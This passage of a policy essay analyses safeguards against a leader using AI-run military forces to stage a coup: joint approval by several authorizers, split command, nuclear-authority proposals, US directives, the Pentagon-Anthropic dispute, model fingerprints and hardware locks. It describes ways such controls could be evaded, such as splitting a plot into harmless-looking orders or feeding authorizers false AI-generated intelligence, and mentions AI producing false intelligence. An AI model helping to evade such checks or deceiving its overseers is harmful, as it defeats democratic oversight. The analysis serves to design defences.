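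Some evidence suggests that war makes coups less likely. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, found that coup risk declined during prolonged wars between states. They had predicted this because such wars block many of the usual ways for elites to plot and carry out a coup. This offers limited reassurance about emergency powers, since a leader who commands obedient machines would not need those methods.

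### Standing idle during a coup

Joint approval could also help a coup by keeping the main force from stopping it. Suppose a president has a guard of 300 robots that answers only to him. The guard occupies the parliament while the rest of the country's AI-run force waits outside the city for approval from three of its five authorizers. The president blocks that approval by detaining three of them. The danger is the same as in Davidson's 10% example, except that here the approval requirement keeps the other 90% idle.

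Requiring fewer authorizers for orders to protect the legislature, such as two of five, would make a rescue easier. But a plotter would describe his own order as protection, and the machines may have no reliable way to tell a rescue from a coup. A standing order to defend the legislature has the same weakness.

Another option is to let any one authorizer switch off every AI-controlled ground unit in the capital, including the president's guard. That would leave the contest to human soldiers, police and crowds, as in the coups Singh studied. But a single disloyal authorizer could then shut down all these units, and the switch would work only on machines that obeyed it.

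Split command does better in this situation because officers could resist without waiting for anyone's signature, much as the separate forces in De Bruin's research did, but it also raises the risk of civil war. Under joint approval, the most important precaution is probably to apply the rule to every armed unit near the capital, however small or ceremonial it seems. A country might survive the machines' inaction if it had plenty of human soldiers nearby, but perhaps not if it had replaced most of its soldiers.

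### What coup prevention does to armies

Rulers who protect themselves from coups often weaken their armies. In *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge (2016) contrasted armies built for war with armies built to prevent coups. Armies built for war promote officers on merit, train realistically, share information and let field commanders make decisions. Armies built to prevent coups may hold back officers who have proved themselves in combat, because a capable general could also lead a coup. They restrict exercises, especially near the capital, discourage units from talking to each other, and send even tactical decisions to headquarters.

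Talmadge compared North and South Vietnam between 1954 and 1975 to explain why armies adopt one set of practices or the other. Her evidence supported the view that regimes respond to the most immediate threat to their survival, which is often a coup even when a foreign enemy is dangerous. That study did not measure results in battle. In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge (2015) argues that authoritarian regimes facing serious coup threats tend to squander their military power.

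Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, used a new dataset to test whether coup-proofing is linked to defeat. States that coup-proofed their militaries appeared substantially less likely to win wars against other states, even after the analysis accounted for regime type and material capability. This is a correlation, and weak states may both fear coups and lose wars for reasons that the analysis missed. Still, it is the best evidence here that protecting against coups can weaken a state in war.

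Joint approval shares little with the most harmful of these practices, since it does not require a military to promote bad officers or cancel exercises. It does overlap with them in how command is organised. In Talmadge's account, armies organised to fight wars give each unit one commander, who can react without waiting for headquarters. Joint approval of missions is compatible with this, because the authorizers issue a single order and field commanders decide how to carry it out. Requiring joint approval for each strike, however, would reproduce the centralised command of regimes that fear their own officers.

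Some related safeguards more closely resemble the harmful practices. Torges suggested separate command systems for air and ground forces, but these could make it harder for units to share information. A ban on AI-run forces near the capital would limit where they could train.

A state can reverse some of the damage that coup prevention does to its army. Talmadge gives the Soviet army of 1937–1941 as an example of such damage. As Nazi Germany became the greater threat, Stalin moved towards practices suited to war, and with Allied aid the army became somewhat more effective. But a democracy that planned to relax its safeguards in wartime would be doing so just when its leaders were most tempted to rush AI into service.

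### Building the check into the machine

Some writers would put the check inside the machine, where it works in a fraction of a second and needs no radio link. Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, by Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University, argues that human approval of the final strike comes too late, because the AI may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, and that approval at every step is too slow. They would write the commander's intent into the software. In their model, a weighting function preserves the slow-changing parts of a system's behaviour, such as its mission and policy limits, and damps or amplifies its rapid reactions depending on the circumstances.

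Santoro makes a similar case in his Modern War Institute article. Suppose intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and a drone spots one. If the van's movements offer systematic clues, designers can in principle build them into a model. If they don't, a tired soldier's intuition is a poor basis for killing someone. Santoro thinks a military should decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians. Human operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing, rather than serve as the main safeguard against each error.

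These arguments are fairly persuasive about mistakes in combat, their intended subject, but less so about coups. If the software is built to follow the commander's intent and the commander intends a coup, better software will only carry out the coup more faithfully. Whoever sets the weights in Annett and Giordano's model has a power close to command, so the case for requiring several independent people applies to the design as well.

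Training AI to refuse unlawful orders deals with coups more directly. Every weapon could check its own orders without slowing down, and an enemy could not disable the check by killing five officials. Davidson and colleagues recommend this training but also explain why it might fail. The law may be ambiguous in a constitutional crisis, and some steps towards a coup may be legal. A leader could use AI to write justifications that the weapons would accept. He could also split the plan into orders that each look harmless, since some kinds of misuse become apparent only over many sessions.

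Militaries may also be reluctant to let weapons judge their orders. Davidson and his co-authors point out that the military AI of 2025 was designed only to follow instructions, and that human operators were responsible for keeping it within the law. To prevent coups, a weapon would sometimes have to refuse an order even when a military leader insisted the order was legal.

Refusal also creates a readiness problem, because a drone that wrongly refuses a proper order fails impotent, just like one that is still waiting for approval from an official who has died. An enemy who learned what makes a weapon refuse could try to trigger a refusal, for example by disguising a military convoy as a civilian one. ARI warns that adversaries can exploit an autonomous system whose behaviour they can predict. The narrow criteria that Torges expects militaries to accept would make refusals easier to predict,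 and so easier to trigger.

Software can check each strike against the mission limits in the seconds available, while human authorizers can take hours to decide whether those limits should change. That gives an authorizer who doubts the leader's account of an emergency time to telephone the speaker of the parliament. For this to work, any change to the limits or to the software that enforces them would have to require the same three signatures as an order to enter the capital.

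## The chain of command and the independence of the authorizers

Armies usually have one person at the top, and joint approval would break with that practice. Having a single commander has democratic as well as military advantages. Voters can punish a president who starts a foolish war, but if three of five officials approved it, each can blame the others, and the voters may have elected none of them. Field commanders also need consistent orders. Five people bargaining over every new objective might settle on a compromise that none of them would have chosen alone, such as dividing their forces between two cities when they could defend only one well.

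More seriously, a veto over an elected leader could itself amount to a coup. Suppose a president orders the force to remove a general who refuses to give up his post. If three of the five authorizers are friends of the general, they can protect him by doing nothing. Or suppose voters elect a president who promised to end a war, and the authorizers withhold approval for the withdrawal. The force would then continue its existing mission and keep fighting the war.

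The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), on military AI, attributes public trust in the armed forces to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" running from elections down to the people who carry out missions.

The objection largely does not apply to split command, which keeps the existing hierarchy and officers' existing duty to refuse unlawful orders. The president can also replace an officer who refuses, which keeps elected leaders in control but weakens the safeguard.

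Joint approval could partly meet the objection by narrowing the veto, for example by letting the president order any withdrawal alone. That would solve the problem of the unwanted war, but it would also let a president plotting a coup send the force away from the capital before his own guard moved in. It might be better to let the president act alone to withdraw forces from abroad but require the authorizers' signatures for any movement at home.

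If some authorizers are legislative leaders, a refusal looks less like military defiance and more like Congress declining to pay for a war. A formal veto might also help with the problem Grewal identified, because an authorizer whose legal job is to decide has less reason to see refusing as political meddling.

### The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons

Americans have long debated a similar question because the president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, quotes the military doctrine that gives the president command of nuclear operations "as the chief executive and head of state". Advisers may join the discussion, but the president does not need their consent.

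The US Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief, but it gives Congress the power to declare war, pay for the armed forces and make rules to govern them. Two proposals to limit the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike draw on those powers. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu first introduced the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act in 2016. It would forbid the president to launch a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized such a strike. Richard Betts, a political scientist, and Matthew Waxman, a law professor, made a more modest proposal in *The President and the Bomb* (2018). Before a first strike, the secretary of defense would certify that the order was valid, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal.

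The Markey–Lieu bill would have Congress rule out a type of attack in advance, which is close to its existing power to decide whether the country goes to war. Betts and Waxman would let the president's own subordinates hold up an order, which opponents can call an intrusion on command. Supporters can reply that the two officials would check only whether the order was valid and legal, not whether the attack was wise. Supporters of joint approval as Torges describes it could not give that reply, because his authorizers judge each order on its merits. Joint approval is therefore more open to constitutional challenge than either nuclear proposal, and no court has settled whether even the nuclear proposals would be constitutional.

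Congress probably has stronger legal authority to regulate what the military does at home. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 already restricts using the army to enforce the law. The joint decision that Torges cited for some domestic emergencies involves the same two officials that Betts and Waxman chose.

The nuclear proposals also face practical objections. Some American allies rely on the threat of first use for their protection, and a public debate in Congress would warn the enemy. Feaver worried about operational details that outsiders cannot see. These objections are weaker against a rule for AI-run forces at home, because no ally depends on the United States being able to deploy them there at short notice.

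Another reply applies to both kinds of weapon. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official who testified alongside Feaver in 2017, pointed out that a president whose commander balked at a launch order could find a new commander or a new secretary of defense. A president could also replace officials who refused to certify an order.

In 2023, Markey and Lieu also sought to ban AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee included such a ban in its draft defence bill in June 2026. The ban would leave the decision to humans but would still allow one person to make it alone.

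China has gone further and made the single commander a formal principle, the "Chairman Responsibility System", which gives the chairman of the Central Military Commission sole authority over nuclear weapons. According to AI Frontiers, China's military also hopes that AI will help leaders steer operations from Beijing, using machines that follow the chairman's orders. This is nearly the opposite of split command. It may protect the leader from disloyal generals, but it does nothing to restrain him. Five Chinese authorizers would probably all depend on the chairman, who also leads the party. The United States could at least choose authorizers from a separately elected Congress and independent courts.

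### What the American rules require

None of the published American rules and plans described here requires several people to approve an order to an AI-run force. The June memorandum defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals" who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". The word "lawful" gives a subordinate some grounds for refusing to join a coup, but the White House does not specify who decides what is lawful. President Trump ordered a classified annex, so the public text may not be the whole policy.

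The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, contains the nearest thing to joint approval. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Three must approve it again before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Certain supervised defences against sudden attacks don't need this review, much as joint approval would leave missile interceptions to the machines.

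These officials approve a type of weapon, and commanders can then use it without asking them again. The directive requires a new review if a modified weapon has substantially different missions, targets or operating environments. That review might catch an attempt to turn the island's drones into a police force for the capital, if someone reported the change. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need, according to Breaking Defense.

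The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September 2026, to add its chain-of-command requirement to the directive. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, discussed what it should change. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had written to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that he was concerned a rapid rewrite could limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. His concern was about human control in general, but it also applies to split command, which depends on officers having enough discretion to refuse.

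Congress may put some of these rules into law. The Senate committee's draft would codify the directive's review process and require that human operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons. Liang describes the House version as less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon. Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee. The Senate draft is meant to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility", which a single commander could do.

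The Pentagon is bringing its drone programmes together. In September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of 30 November gave the command until 1 October 2027 to begin operating under a single four-star headquarters (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

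A single headquarters does not necessarily put one general in charge of every drone in battle. The Senate draft includes a similar command that would train forces and develop doctrine, while other commands would use those forces in operations. Each military service will also set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). But all of these organizations would still answer to the secretary of defense and the president, so dividing the work between headquarters would not restrain either of them.

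### Who chooses the authorizers

Requiring three of five authorizers to approve an order does little good if the leader picks all five. A leader who can appoint and dismiss three of them can get any order approved or blocked. If the leader holds one of the posts, he should control at most one of the other four, so that he always needs the agreement of someone he doesn't control.

The existing American models fail this test. The officials who review autonomous weapons all work in the Pentagon, and the president can fire both of the officials in the Betts–Waxman plan. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned rather than do it, his deputy also refused, and the third in line carried out the order, all in one evening. The refusals helped turn the public and Congress against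 Nixon, but that took time, and a plotter who had surrounded the parliament with robots might need just one evening to seize power.

Federal judges would be harder to remove because they serve for life, but they may know little about military operations and could be slow to question a claimed emergency. Legislative leaders don't owe their posts to the president, although some will belong to his party and may fear his supporters. A mixed group seems best. It might include the president, the secretary of defense, a senior officer with a fixed term and the legislative leaders of both main parties. If the president could dismiss the officer as well as the secretary, he would control three posts, so the officer would need strong protection from dismissal.

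Authorizers can also be formally independent and still defer to one another. A colonel may sign because the head of the armed forces, sitting at the same table, has signed. Singh's example of the silent commanders suggests that a meeting is a bad way to collect approvals. Each authorizer could instead decide separately, before learning how the others voted. They would still need a way to confer privately, so that one who saw signs of a plot could warn the rest.

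### How several safeguards can fail together

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan described three ways that adding guards or backup systems can make a nuclear facility less secure. An extra component may have a fault that disables the others, people may make less effort because they expect someone else to catch a problem, and managers may take more risks because they feel better protected.

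An extra authorizer who turns traitor needs accomplices to do harm, unlike an extra guard, who can act alone. But adding authorizers without requiring more signatures still raises the risk of misuse, because a plotter has more people to recruit from. If each person has a 5% chance of backing a coup (an invented figure), moving from three required signatures out of five to three out of seven more than triples the chance of misuse, from 0.12% to about 0.38%.

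Sagan's second danger could affect any joint approval system, because each authorizer may assume that the lawyers, the intelligence staff or the other four have checked the order properly. His third could arise if officials accept broader mission limits because five important people will be watching. It would help to give each authorizer a particular question to answer, such as whether the threat is real or whether the order is legal, and to record who answered it. This would also restore some of the individual responsibility that a single commander provides.

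The authorizers' biggest shared weakness may be their information. If one AI system summarises the intelligence for all five, they could all approve the wrong order in good faith. In September 2026, for instance, AI reportedly produced false intelligence about a Chinese ship. Five people given the same false account would have been little better than one at catching the mistake.

Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, describes how such a mistake could spread. An error in one AI model, or false data an adversary has planted, passes into other systems that rely on it. People who trust the machines too much may miss it. Senior leaders may not know that AI has shaped their picture of events, because its output reached them through an analyst's summary or an ordinary sensor network. Shanahan is writing about nuclear decisions, but authorizers of an AI-run force would depend on many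 of the same kinds of systems.

An accident of this kind might start a war, and a plotter could produce the same effect on purpose. Someone who controlled the shared system could show the authorizers a fake terrorist attack on the parliament and ask them to send robots to defend it. He would not need to bribe or threaten anyone. This is one way to achieve joint capture, which raised the risk of misuse about eighteenfold in the earlier example.

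Shanahan wants intelligence staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. The House defence bill would require guidelines for AI that materially influences decisions about the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Disclosure would help the authorizers know when to be suspicious of an assessment, but they would also need another source to check it against. At least one authorizer should have a separate intelligence staff whose AI comes from a different developer. If the order is to enter the capital, the simplest check may be to telephone people there.

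### Could a leader remove the rule?

Even a well-designed rule protects nobody if the leader can cancel it before staging a coup. Internal policy is the easiest kind of rule to change. The June memorandum revoked its predecessor, National Security Memorandum-25, in one sentence and ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 in another. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the Pentagon must notify the defence committees of changes to the directive within 30 days. A coup could be over before Congress learned of the change.

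A statute is harder to remove, because the president needs Congress to repeal it. He might still ignore it, or find lawyers to argue that it violates his powers as commander-in-chief. A clear law gives soldiers who are inclined to refuse an order a reason to do so, but it has no such effect on a machine unless someone has built the law into it. A statute would therefore have its effect mainly in advance, by controlling how the military buys, tests and updates its weapons.

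Contracts with AI companies could also require joint approval. Davidson and colleagues argued that governments cannot unilaterally change the terms of service for AI they procure, so a company could make restrictions a condition of sale. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, tested this idea in 2026, although the restrictions at issue did not concern joint approval.

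In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic and three other companies. According to Anthropic, Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. The Pentagon then asked AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its policies but refused to permit mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in a fully autonomous weapon.

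On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from working with it, allowing up to six months to move away from its products. Anthropic challenged these measures in two federal courts on 9 March, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Davidson and his co-authors were right in the narrow sense that the government could not make Anthropic change its terms, but it could punish the company and turn to other suppliers. Buying from several developers, as the paper advises, also makes it easier for a government to avoid any one company's conditions. Contracts would restrain a government much more if every capable supplier insisted on the same terms, though some might see a rival's refusal as a chance to win the government's business.

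The June memorandum made such resistance harder. It directed agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allowed waivers of up to a year where national security requires them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that observers largely consider this a response to the Anthropic dispute. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which the military depends, or materially modify it without the government's approval.

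That requirement makes sense because a company that could switch off an army would have dangerous power of its own, and its executives are among the people who Davidson and colleagues fear might stage a coup. But the requirement also means a company could not enforce the joint approval rule by shutting down weapons that broke it. If the United States wanted an off-switch outside the chain of command, a public body such as a court or a legislative office would have to hold it.

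A technical lock would use a chip inside each weapon to check for three signatures, in line with Torges's preference for hardware. A leader who wanted to remove the lock would have to replace the chips or find a flaw in them, and the engineers he asked for help might refuse or tell others. That protection would weaken if AI could do the engineers' work.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a way to detect tampering with the AI models. Developers would compute a digital fingerprint of each model just after training and store it in several safe places, so that a later check would reveal any change. The legislature and a court could each keep a copy of the fingerprint. This method would not stop anyone from replacing a model, and it would detect a change only if inspectors could examine the actual weapons.

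A lock and a statute work better together, because a president could openly order the lock removed if there were no statute, and a statute alone would not stop the machines from carrying out his orders. The combination works especially well if the law makes it a crime to alter the lock and gives inspectors outside the Pentagon access to the machines.

Davidson and his co-authors accept that a determined leader could remove many of their safeguards, but argue that many potential plotters may be opportunists who would seize power only if they could do so easily. Removing a safeguard could also harm other powerful people and give them a reason to resist. The Anthropic dispute offers some support for this, since lawmakers responded with calls for new rules and several bills, though they did not stop the Pentagon from acting.

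The argument seems strong for a president who is furious at a court ruling and already has an obedient army. If he first had to repeal a law and alter thousands of machines, he might reconsider, and others would have time to organise. The argument is weaker for a patient leader who removes the rule during a war, arguing that it slows the army down, and uses the force at home two years later. Davidson and colleagues expect safeguards with few practical drawbacks to be harder to remove. A rule confined to large decisions and deployments at home would give such a leader much less of an excuse to remove it than a rule that had delayed every strike.
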